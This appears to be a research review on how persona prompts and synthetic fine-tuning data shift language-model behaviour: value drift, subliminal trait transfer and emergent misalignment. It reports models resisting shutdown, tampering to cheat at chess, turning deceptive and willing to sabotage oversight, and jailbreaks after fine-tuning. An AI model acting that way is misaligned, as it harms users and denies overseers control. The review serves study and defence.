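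The team tried four personas (Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie) on GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B. It induced them with a system prompt or with examples in the conversation, and also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to adopt the Voldemort and Stalin personas. When GPT-4.1 was asked who it was, its answer was Voldemort under every method, but the rest of its behaviour differed widely between methods.

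| How GPT-4.1 became Voldemort | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the conversation | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning that tied the persona to a formatting tag | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt of two sentences | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The team was surprised that a two-sentence system prompt could match or outdo fine-tuning. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same replies, the value drift under the system prompt was 0.58 instead of 0.64, and the order of the methods stayed the same. A reader of the post objected that other work had found a large gap between prompted and fine-tuned personas on adversarial prompts, and wondered whether large models follow system prompts better than small ones. The post compares prompting with fine-tuning on only one model, so its results don't settle this. Its fine-tuning data was also one particular set of facts,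 and a richer set might have produced a deeper Voldemort persona.

The wording of the prompt changed the model's behaviour more than it changed how fully the model adopted the persona. Across five versions of the Voldemort prompt, adoption depth ranged from 0.85 to 0.99, while value drift ranged from 0.18 to 0.66. The prompt that gave only the character's name produced the lowest drift. A deployer who checked only that the model sounded like Voldemort would have judged the five prompts equivalent.

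Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly kept its own identity under the Voldemort system prompt. Its adoption depth was 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama, and it seldom refused the identity questions outright. Its values drifted little, which is reassuring to anyone who deploys it, but this is little evidence of how the model would behave if it took on the character.

Marie Curie is more informative, because models adopted her deeply with almost no drift. So is "Spiral", a mystical persona that others had come across in GPT-4o, which reached a depth of 0.81 and refused all 40 harmful requests. Those 40 were probably eight answers to each of five different requests, since the panel has five such requests and most configurations got eight runs. As with the waiter's allergy questions, the number of different requests is what counts, and five without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

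Berczi and colleagues plotted depth of identity adoption against value drift for all their configurations and found that no model changed its behaviour without adopting the identity. This may not hold generally, so checking identity, though easy, may not be enough to rule out a change in behaviour. Two of the six components of value drift can be scored only when the model speaks in character, so the measure can understate drift in models that don't adopt the identity. And the GPT-4.1 model that *Story Imprinting* fine-tuned on tales of rude customers gave harmful advice without taking on any named character.

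Value drift would not help the museum much, because five of its six components concern refusals and misaligned values. A captain who agreed that Rembrandt had painted everything in the building could still score close to zero. The museum can copy the structure, with one score for the character and another for the behaviour it relies on, and write its own items for the second. Those items should be open questions rather than leading ones. When the team replaced leading questions with open ones, one score for Voldemort's in-character excuses fell from 0.94 to 0.55, and another score, for a fine-tuned model's description of its own role, fell from 0.80 to 0.

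### Characters built from examples

A persona prompt can consist of sample dialogue instead of a description. For an earlier post, *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (2026), the same team placed harmless questions and answers about Hitler's life before a test question. The answers covered details such as his birthplace and taste in music, and no single one was enough to identify him. The team varied the number of these facts and, for each number, asked the model five questions about its identity and five about its views, 20 times each.

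Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler in half of its answers once it had seen about six facts, and in nearly all of them by 15. Its answers about other subjects also became less aligned. A judge model scored alignment from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers, and Llama's score on the five questions fell from about 92 to about 53. The post also gives a figure of 20 to 30 for 32 facts and doesn't explain the difference. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell only from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler in about 90% of its answers, but its alignment score stayed between 70 and 80.

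Why should the switch come so suddenly? The post treats each fact as evidence about who is speaking, which is the rule that Marks and colleagues apply to training examples. The evidence adds up in the logarithm of the odds:

log odds(persona) = starting value + shift from fine-tuning + shift from examples

Suppose the odds against the persona start at 4,096 to 1, and each fact multiplies the odds in its favour by 4. After three facts the odds are still 64 to 1 against, a probability of about 1.5%. After six they are even, and after nine they are 64 to 1 in favour. These numbers are invented, but the team fitted the same kind of S-shaped curve. Nearly all the visible change happens between the third fact and the ninth. A museum that gives its captain three sample dialogues and sees no harm has therefore learned little about the effect of six, and should test the exact number it plans to deploy.

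Researchers can reasonably disagree about whether any of this is a real change of persona. A model that sees a dozen answers drawn from one man's life may simply infer that the user wants an impression of him, and give one. The questions about views do not rule this out. One asks what the model would do as ruler of the world, and a model doing a good impression of him would also give a harmful answer. *Personascope* partly supports this reading. It classes personas from plain examples as surface role-play, because the models readily claimed the name but dropped it when asked to step out of character. GPT-4.1, given 32 examples of Voldemort, refused to help a leader silence journalists.

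The evidence for a deeper change comes from how examples and fine-tuning interact. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts, then put ordinary AI-assistant answers in the conversation as counter-evidence. This counter-evidence recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five. The formula predicts this drop if both methods move the same quantity and fine-tuning keeps pushing it further.

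Other results from the post fit less well. The archaic bird names that had a broad effect in fine-tuning produced essentially no shift as examples in a conversation, even with 90 of them. The team's explanation is that examples work only when they point to a character the model already learned well in pretraining. This is plausible, but it means that a deployer cannot substitute quick tests with examples for tests of a fine-tuned model. In the team's early findings on whether models are aware that they are imitating someone, some answers showed awareness and others did not. Whether a model believes its role is a separate question from what it does in the role, and a visitor who is told that Rembrandt painted *Girl with a Pearl Earring* is misinformed in either case.

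### What a persona does to accuracy

The museum's captain is supposed to be knowledgeable, but there is evidence that playing a character can make a model less accurate, even when the character is an expert. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, gave six models 12 personas, eight of them experts in fields such as mathematics and writing, and wrote each persona at three lengths. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest.

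Results on open-ended tasks were more mixed. On a ten-point scale, expert personas matched to the task raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science questions, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. With a "safety monitor" persona, a model refused 70.9% of harmful requests on one benchmark, up from 53.2%.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona strengthens what a model learned in post-training, such as tone, format and refusal, but interferes with its recall of facts learned in pretraining. If so, a model playing the captain may be charming and safe but get facts about Vermeer wrong. Not every persona improves safety, however. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average refusal rate over three benchmarks was 60.3% with the default prompt, 67.3% with the matching persona and 59.4% averaged over all 12 personas, so a persona with some other job did not make the model safer. Two models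 that their developers had trained on the output of a reasoning model refused almost nothing to begin with, and no persona changed that.

Expert prompting lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.4 points for Mistral-7B but by 22 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's score in the social sciences fell to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Losing some knowledge would not by itself push a model below chance, so part of the drop may come from how it phrased or chose its answers. For the two reasoning models, a matching expert persona did no better than a random one on open-ended tasks, and Hu and colleagues conclude that the added text produced the gains. A neutral text of equal length, such as a page about opening hours, would have tested this directly, but the experiments did not include one.

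Ji and colleagues found almost the opposite on facts, using mostly larger models and open-ended requests from real users. A judge model rated domain correctness higher with a persona in seven of the eight models, by 0.5 to 9 percentage points. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 got worse, by 4.6 points. Answers also gained expert depth in six of the models, by 8 to 20 points in all but the two that barely moved. Both findings may be right, because picking one of four options tests recall, while a checklist for a long answer also rewards covering more of the topic, and a model playing a cardiologist is more likely to mention the dosage. But the judge did not look anything up, so it could have missed fluent errors.

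The largest effect in their study was that personas made models worse at following checkable instructions, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a ban on commas. They attached the same instructions to both versions of each task and used a program to check the replies. With a persona, compliance fell by 17 to 30 points in every model. They also report that personas led models to invent more specifics, such as citations, but this effect was small. The score for avoiding unsupported specifics changed by between −2.5 and +0.9 points. If the museum's system prompt requires every reply to stay under 80 words and end with directions to the nearest lift, the museum should test those rules with the captain persona, separately from his corrections.

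A captain persona also has a date of death. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) study prompts whose concepts clash, such as a request for a unicorn with two horns. They had four models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, and asked them about American presidents from before and after each death. Without a role, the models answered every question correctly. One would expect a model playing a role to answer questions about the character's lifetime and to respond that it doesn't know about anything later.

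Models playing a dead character seldom declined to answer questions about presidents who took office after the character's death. Llama-3.1-8B declined 18.7% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6%, while Gemma-2-9b and GPT-4.1-nano almost never did. Some replies claimed ignorance and then gave an answer anyway. Llama, playing Marie Curie, said that she did not know the 46th president, asked her husband, and reported that it was Joe Biden. Even though the facts were easy, accuracy also fell by about 8 points in Llama, Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano, but hardly at all in Claude. The drop also appeared when the models played living people, so the character's death cannot fully explain it.

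Questions about the release dates of artworks are closer to the museum's work. Llama answered 85% of these yes-or-no questions correctly without a role and 38.6% with one. A score below 50% suggests that the role systematically biased its answers, since a model that had only forgotten the dates would guess and get about half right. When the researchers told the models the year of the character's death and had them check dates against it, the share of questions Llama declined, among those it should have declined, rose by 75.5 percentage points. But its accuracy on the questions it did answer fell by a further 6.5 points.

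Bai and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what a dead character ought to know, so the museum has to decide this for its own captain. Suppose he died in 1702 and a visitor says that Monet painted *The Starry Night*. A model playing him faithfully will respond as if it had never heard of Monet or Van Gogh, and the test will count that as a failure. The museum should state in the prompt that the captain knows the whole collection, and should report results separately for works made after his death. It should also test the neutral prompt, which Bai and colleagues did not use.

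### When the users change

The tests so far have varied the character but kept the users the same. *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory* (Li, Lang and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model fine-tuned for role-play degrades when its inputs differ from its training data. The paper divides the input into a user profile, a character and the dialogue so far, any of which can shift. In its benchmark of 17,000 samples, user shift means moving from profiles in English to profiles in German, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese or Korean, with matching cultural backgrounds. Character shift means moving from real people to fictional ones. Dialogue compositional shift means recombining familiar material, for example into conversations of eight turns instead of four.

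Their measure builds on mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the amount that the input X reveals about the response Y. It is zero if the replies would be the same whoever was asking and whatever they had said. The team compares the model's responses, Yθ, with reference responses, Y, from the dataset. It also adds to the input a piece of reasoning, R, in which another model works out how the user, the character and the dialogue bear on the reply:

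R-EMI = I(X, R; Yθ) − I(X, R; Y)

R-EMID = R-EMI on familiar inputs − R-EMI on new inputs

R-EMID stands for "reasoning-based effective mutual information difference", and a higher value means a larger loss. Suppose that on familiar inputs the model's replies carry 2.0 units of information about the input and the reference replies carry 2.2, so R-EMI is −0.2. If on new inputs the model's replies become more generic and carry 1.5 units, while the reference replies are more specific and carry 2.3, R-EMI falls to −0.8 and R-EMID is 0.6.

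The team compared the measure with the scores that judge models gave 11 language models under 11 shifts. R-EMI correlated with the scores at 0.78, compared with 0.12 for a version without the reasoning step. Deployers most want to know how much scores will drop, but R-EMID correlated with that drop at only 0.46, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation.

Li, Lang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the loss:

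R-EMID ≤ √(2/3) × Ĥ × (√D_user + √D_character + √D_dialogue) + 8 × Δ^(1/4)

Each D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between old and new inputs, a measure of difference that is zero when the two distributions are identical. Ĥ reflects how uncertain the responses are at worst, and Δ reflects how far the model's responses are from the reference ones. The formula assumes that the right response to a given input stays the same. The effects of the three shifts add up, and small shifts have a disproportionate effect, since halving a divergence cuts its term by only 29%. The formula gives only a weak guarantee, because even if Δ were 0.0001, the last term would be 0.8, while the measured values of R-EMID ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.4. The paper acknowledges that the bound is not tight.

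Using both this limit and the judges' scores, Li, Lang and colleagues found that user shift was the most harmful of the three, and that moving from English to Chinese carried the highest risk. They argue that a new kind of user also brings new characters and topics. A simpler explanation is that their user shift changed the language, while their character shift replaced real people with fictional ones. The ranking may reflect the size of the shifts they chose as much as it reflects users and characters in general.

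Few deployers will compute R-EMID, because it requires reference responses and two specially trained models, but the three shifts are still a useful list of what to vary. A museum that has tested its captain in English should also test him in the other languages its visitors write. It should run the neutral prompt in each language too, because a model may correct fewer claims in Korean under any prompt. If the correction rate falls from 90% in English to 84% in Korean under the neutral prompt, and from 81% to 66% under the captain prompt, then playing the captain lowers the rate by 9 points in English and 18 in Korean.

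## Checking what synthetic fine-tuning data teaches beyond its subject

Instead of prompting its guide to speak as a sea captain, the museum could fine-tune it on synthetic data. Another model would write 5,000 short conversations in which visitors make claims about the collection and an old captain corrects the false ones. The fine-tuned guide may do better than the prompted one, because the data covers the behaviour that the museum relies on. But fine-tuning would change the model's weights, so the museum could not rely on its earlier tests. It would also have to check what else the model had learned from the conversations.

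Commercial developers face the same problem. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. It emerged after deployment that the data had made the model more dishonest.

### Reading the data

The easiest check is to read the dataset and guess how it will change the model. To test how well this works, Ye and colleagues needed many datasets with known side effects, but only a few dozen existed, so they automated the search for more. They chose eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, sounding distressed and talking as if it were the nineteenth century, and looked for ordinary-looking datasets that would make a model show them. Each dataset had about 150 prompts and answers.

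In one of their four search methods, a language model wrote short descriptions of possible datasets and then the datasets themselves. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on each dataset and scored the result on how often the behaviour appeared, how natural the data looked, and how poorly other models could guess the data's effect. The best descriptions went into the next round with small edits. Another method used reinforcement learning to train a model to rewrite ordinary answers, and the remaining two rewrote or filtered existing data.

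A search like this can select datasets that score well only because the judge makes mistakes. The team therefore rescored the candidates with stronger judge models that the search had never used. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 (72%) still raised the target behaviour above its normal rate. The prompts in one of these 6,575 datasets are everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model fine-tuned on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

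Three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family then read each dataset and tried to pick its side effect from the list of eight. All three missed it for 20% of the datasets. When another model had to name four possible side effects without seeing a list, all four guesses were wrong for 19% of the datasets.

The team also gave 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers. The 21 who passed an attention check made 168 predictions and were right 63% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time on the same datasets. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most datasets produced several of the eight behaviours and the team counted any of them as correct.

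These figures overstate how well both groups did. In the study, 67% of the datasets made models resist shutdown, so someone who always gave that answer would have scored higher than the researchers without reading anything. GPT-5.6 Sol also often gave that answer when it missed the target behaviour. If only the target behaviour counts as correct, the researchers were right 21% of the time and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

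A model's prediction is therefore useful, but a prediction of no side effects doesn't show that a dataset has none. The museum's own data may be less risky than this collection, because the team searched for datasets whose effects were hard to predict. Nobody knows how common such effects are in unoptimised data. Many of the effects were also modest, and some disappeared when the team repeated the fine-tuning. However, 72% of the datasets had their effect on all five other models the team tried, from two model families, so using a different model would not have offered much protection.

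### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Fine-tuning data can teach a model a trait even when a reader would find almost no sign of it in the data, an effect that Cloud and colleagues (2025) named subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves owls. The teacher then continues short lists of random-looking numbers, and the experimenter discards every reply that contains anything else. A "student" model, which starts as a copy of the same base model, trains on the remaining replies without seeing the system prompt. When asked afterwards for its favourite animal, the student often says "owl".

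Why would numbers carry a love of owls? Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the original theoretical argument, which depends on teacher and student starting from the same weights. In a simple version, the teacher began as an exact copy of the student, and a little training on owls moved its weights by Δ. On any input, its output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix of how sensitive the output is to each weight. If the student takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its own weights move by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's is

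Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

This holds for any input, including a list of numbers. By imitating the teacher on numbers, the student moves towards the weights that produce a preference for owls, or at worst not away from them. The argument doesn't establish how large the effect will be. It also fails if the student started from different weights, because its J is then a different matrix.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues note in *Beyond Owls* (2026) that the original experiments found no transfer between different base models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang and colleagues have since shown that transfer does not strictly require a shared starting point. They used small models, including the Pythia family, whose developers had published versions with different starting weights and training data orders. For each pairing of teacher and student versions, they counted how often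 a student preferred the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

| What teacher and student share | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

So having a model from another family write the data should greatly weaken this kind of transfer, at least when the data is as narrow as lists of numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can cross between models more easily when the prompts are broader. Text about many subjects can contain more faint hints of the trait, and Feng, Springer and colleagues report that people and judge models can often spot them.

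The training method also affects transfer, in particular the rank of a LoRA adapter, which is the width of its two thin matrices. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at middling ranks and absent when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues dispute that transfer is strongest at middling ranks. Low ranks need larger learning rates, and once the team tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained.

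Feng, Springer and colleagues found that penalising large weight changes made stray traits transfer more strongly, though one might expect it to keep them out. Training on more examples had the same effect, provided the examples were new and not repeats. The researchers suggest that such constraints push the student towards simple solutions, and that loving cats is a simpler way to match the teacher's numbers than memorising them. They report each set-up at the learning rate that transferred the trait best, so a deployer who picked a learning rate for other reasons might see less transfer.

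A test can miss a learned trait if its system prompt differs from the one used in training. Nief and colleagues used Qwen's default system prompt to train a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. At rank 32, 50.4% of the student's answers mentioned wolves under the same system prompt, but only 12.9% did with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. A tester who changed the system prompt after training could therefore conclude that nothing had transferred. The wording of the question can also hide a trait. Many of the students in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's favourite animal when given everyday requests, such as one for a short story.

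Synthetic data can pass on skills as well as simple preferences, such as a liking for owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student learns a single direction in its internal activity that stands in for the teacher's system prompt, and that traits transfer to the extent that adding such a direction can produce them. Dubiński and colleagues found a larger effect than they could reproduce with a single direction. They trained a teacher to count letters in phrases and had it answer ordinary instructions, from which they removed anything about letters or spelling. A student trained on 11,000 of these answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8%. The best single direction the team could find raised the score only to 48.8%.

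They also trained students on number sequences from a teacher that cheats at chess by tampering with the game. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. This is an alarming result, but these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 likeliest tokens at each step, which contain far more information than text does. A museum that receives only finished conversations would be in a safer position. (The letter-counting students did learn from text alone.)

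The museum's risk comes mostly from the instructions it gives the writer. Suppose the system prompt for generating the data describes a captain who flatters his guests, and the museum later deletes every flattering line. If the writer and the guide share a base model, the guide may still pick up some of the flattery. Leaving flattery out of the instructions would be better.

### Students that take on their teacher's identity

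Some traits pass between unrelated models through style, so using a different writer is only a partial fix. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* (2026) describes an experiment on this. The experimenter collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from several well-known chat models, dropped every example that mentioned an AI model or company, and fine-tuned other models on the rest. The fine-tuned models then answered each of 22 questions about their identity eight times.

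The open base model OLMo-3-32B identified as Claude in 2.8% of its answers after training on human-written replies, and in 52.8% after training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4. Training on GPT-4o's answers raised the rate at which it claimed to be a GPT model from 45.5% to 70.5%, while answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect. Results varied much more among models that were already post-trained. Training on Claude's answers raised one large Qwen model's rate of identifying as Claude from 4.0% to 40.3%, but hardly changed the Nemotron models.

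The post attributes the effect to pretraining text, which now includes a good deal of writing by chat models, often with the model's name attached. A model trained on this text learns what Claude sounds like and associates that style with the name Claude. In support of this explanation, the effect was larger in base models with more recent training data, and the students mostly named older, more famous members of the teacher's family instead of the exact model that had taught them. Shared starting weights play no part here, so this is closer to the persona account than to the owl result.

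If models learn the identity from the style of the answers, changing that style should remove the effect. The experimenter had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in unformatted caveman speech, so that a list of places in Brazil became "Brazil have many cities." The effect nearly disappeared in two of the three models tested. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, it fell from 66 points to 28, so the content of the answers may also matter for that model.

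In the caveman test, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the final version of the text, so the rewriting removed both Sonnet's obvious style and any subtler traces of Sonnet. The test therefore does not show which of them mattered. The study is also small, with one training run per set-up.

To test whether the Qwen model that called itself Claude had also started to think like Claude, the experimenter asked it 20 questions about sensitive Chinese topics, five times each. It still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China every time, whereas the real Claude and GPT-4o hedged. So a model can take on a new name and keep its old opinions, at least on subjects where its developer probably trained it firmly. The museum should ask its captain who built him, because a wrong answer would embarrass it, but the answer would reveal little about whether he still corrects visitors.

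### Wrong advice and broad harm

Unlike the side effects described so far, emergent misalignment comes from faulty data. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) shows that the effect also occurs outside code. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, along with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested it on 44 open-ended prompts. A judge model counted replies that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

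Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the sets of correct answers did. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model first suggests robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, partly because models trained on the obvious ones tended to give absurd replies, which the judge counted as incoherent. A version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect can't simply be safety training wearing off.

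The model that writes the captain's lines will make mistakes, so his training data will contain some subtly wrong answers, such as confidently crediting a Vermeer to Rembrandt, even though the museum doesn't plan to train him on bad advice. Wang and colleagues found that the damage depended on the share of wrong answers in the data, so a few accidental mistakes should matter much less than a dataset of deliberate ones. They also found that training on text written by people led to broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned or came out of training slightly incoherent.

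To see what fine-tuning had changed, the team compared the model's internal activity before and after. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into many separate features, each of which is active on a fairly specific kind of text. The comparison had four steps:

1. Run both models on the 44 test prompts and record the average activity of each of the 2.1 million features.
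2. Subtract the average before training from the average after it, and keep the 1,000 features that rose most.
3. Add each of these features to the original model's activity and see whether it becomes misaligned, then subtract it from the fine-tuned model and see whether it recovers.
4. Read the passages on which the remaining features are most active.

Ten features stood out. Wang and colleagues call the strongest the "toxic persona" feature. It is the feature for morally dubious characters that Marks and colleagues cite. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned. Subtracting it removed almost all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code, but only some from the model trained on bad legal advice.

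OpenAI proposes using features like the toxic persona feature as an early warning during training. This feature distinguished the misaligned models in the study from the rest, sometimes using a single prompt. Its activation began to rise when as little as 5% of the data was incorrect, in some cases before the model's sampled answers showed any misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies a similar comparison to trace the misalignment back to the training data.

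This is promising, but the museum should not expect too much from it. The team picked the features by comparing misaligned models with the original, so it is no great surprise that they separate models of the same kind. A customer who fine-tunes through a company's servers can't look inside the model at all. And a feature for villains may stay quiet in a captain whose only fault is that he agrees with everyone. In another of the team's experiments, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks showed no broad misalignment on the 44 prompts, yet it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. (Persona vectors, which offer another way to screen data and models, come up in a later section.)

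### Damage to the model's other characters

According to the persona account, bad data turns the Assistant into a worse character but doesn't change the model's other characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suspect that such data also damages the model's general ability to play characters. If they are right, a deployer who fine-tunes a model and then adds a persona prompt could get a cruder character than the same prompt produced before fine-tuning.

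The experiment used three versions each of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code, and a control fine-tuned on secure code. Every version played 100 characters and rated 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times per statement. Two measures from the benchmark in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) summarise the ratings.

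- **Moral susceptibility** is the amount by which average ratings differ between characters. A model that answered identically as a nun and as a pirate would score zero.
- **Moral robustness** is 1/σ, where σ is the average standard deviation of the ten ratings that the same character gives the same statement. A model that changes its mind on every repeat scores low.

After training on insecure code, susceptibility rose by 70% on average and robustness fell by 75%. Higher susceptibility means that the characters differ more, but they seem to have become caricatures rather than improved. Their ratings moved to the ends of the scale. GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 19% of its original answers, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code.

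The fall in robustness is weaker evidence because the secure-code versions lost 60% of their robustness, so most of the loss came from fine-tuning itself. A 60% fall means that σ, the variation across repeated ratings, is about two and a half times as large, and a 75% fall means it is about four times as large. Unstable ratings did move further after insecure code, often by two points or more, compared with usually one point after secure code.

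A general loss of ability does not explain these changes. None of the four models lost detectable accuracy on MMLU, the academic exam, and GPT-4o still looked up numbers in a table perfectly under the same response format. But susceptibility rose by only 4% to 16% after training on other harmful datasets, such as bad medical advice, and several of those increases were small compared with their margins of error. Inside one of the Qwen models, activity also varied in fewer directions across persona prompts after training on insecure code. This fits the hypothesis, but the result rests on a single training run for each kind of code.

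Han and colleagues showed that questionnaires predict behaviour poorly, so these ratings are not a reliable forecast of what a model will do in a moral dilemma. Costa and Vicente use them only to see how finely and how steadily a model plays its roles. The museum can use the same approach without the moral questions. If its fine-tuned model plays both the captain and the governess, the museum can put the same false claim to each of them ten times and check whether their answers have become less stable or more extreme than before fine-tuning.

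### Harm from harmless data

The control versions in Costa and Vicente's study hint that even harmless training data can lower a model's alignment. After training on secure code, which contains nothing objectionable, one Qwen model dropped from 93.1 to 82.1 on a 100-point alignment scale, and the other from 88.8 to 83.5. The two GPT models did not drop.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's safety training even when the customer doesn't intend it to. Most later work varied the data, but Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, varied the training objective, which is the quantity that training is designed to improve. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and four other small models on school mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, using up to 800,000 tokens of data.

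To assess harm, they then measured how often five jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) succeeded, and how often the model endorsed statements typical of the "Dark Triad" traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The results below are for Llama after training on mathematics.

| Objective | What the model learns to do | Average jailbreak success | Dark Triad drift with the most training |
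|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Reproduce the given answer | 8.5% | Yes |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Prefer a good answer to a bad one | 9.1% | Yes |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Reproduce the answer after a tag such as "safe" | 9.5% | Some |
| Inoculation prompting | Reproduce the answer, with half the prompts openly asking for bad behaviour | 10.1% | Yes |
| Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) | Reproduce the good answer and prefer it to a bad one | 6.8% | None detected |
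| KL-regularised fine-tuning | Reproduce the answer while staying close to the original model's predictions | 11.5% | None detected |

The last objective adds a penalty to the ordinary one:

loss = task loss + λ × D(new model, original model)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models predict the same next-token probabilities and grows as their predictions differ more. λ sets the weight given to this divergence.

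Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the training objective has little effect on safety with 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, but a large effect with 200,000 or more. They say that models become vulnerable fastest under supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and that KL regularisation slows the damage. The averages in the table do not fit this very well, because supervised fine-tuning has the second-lowest jailbreak rate and KL regularisation the highest. Averaging over all amounts of training can hide a steep rise at the end, but that would not explain why KL regularisation, the supposedly safer method, did worst. On the other three subjects, the six averages are within two points of one another, about the size of their margins of error.

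ORPO's low jailbreak rate also needs a caveat, because ORPO and DPO both train on good and bad answers, and the team used unsafe answers as the bad ones. These models therefore received some safety training that the others did not. ORPO also learned less mathematics. With 800,000 tokens, it answered 60.0% of the test questions correctly, compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting, while jailbreaks succeeded at nearly the same rate for both (8.7% and 9.3%).

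The result on Dark Triad traits is more consistent. The drift was small until about 400,000 tokens and then grew under ordinary supervised training, even though the data was only correct mathematics. But these traits were measured by self-report, from the statements the models endorsed, and the same models stayed mostly stable on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias. The museum therefore could not infer from this drift that its captain had stopped correcting people.

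KL regularisation might well keep the museum guide's character steady, but in experiments by Feng, Springer and colleagues, penalties that hold a model near its starting point strengthened subliminal learning. This result and the one from Vennemeyer and colleagues may both be right, since the first concerns hidden traits in model-written data and the second concerns drift on ordinary tasks. If so, the penalty would suit data from a trustworthy source better than data from a teacher with unwanted traits.

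### The order of checks

The museum can do most of its checking before it pays for the full training run, starting with a random sample of the conversations. If 5% of the captain's answers were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain at least one error about 95% of the time. A curator should read the sample, because the reader has to be able to recognise an error. The museum should also read the instructions it gave the writer, since a trait can pass invisibly from them into the data.

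Next, it should ask several models what side effects the data might have, first without a list and then with one that includes "agrees with visitors' false claims". It should write the predictions down before training and add a test for each. A wrong prediction adds only a few extra test questions. It should still run the tests if the models predict no side effects.

The third check is a small training run. The museum can train one copy of the guide on a few hundred of the captain's conversations, and a control copy on the same visitors' messages paired with the original guide's replies. If both copies get worse at something, fine-tuning itself is the likely cause. If only the copy trained on the captain's conversations gets worse, the cause is probably in the captain's replies. Both training runs need repeating, because some side effects do not reappear.

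Passing a small run is only weak evidence that the full run will pass. If the conversations average 160 tokens, all 5,000 come to 800,000 tokens, the largest amount Vennemeyer and colleagues tried. A trial with 300 conversations comes to 48,000 tokens, in the range where they saw hardly any drift. Subliminal transfer also grows with the number of different examples. The museum should therefore save copies of the model at several points during the full run and test each one to see whether a small change is growing.

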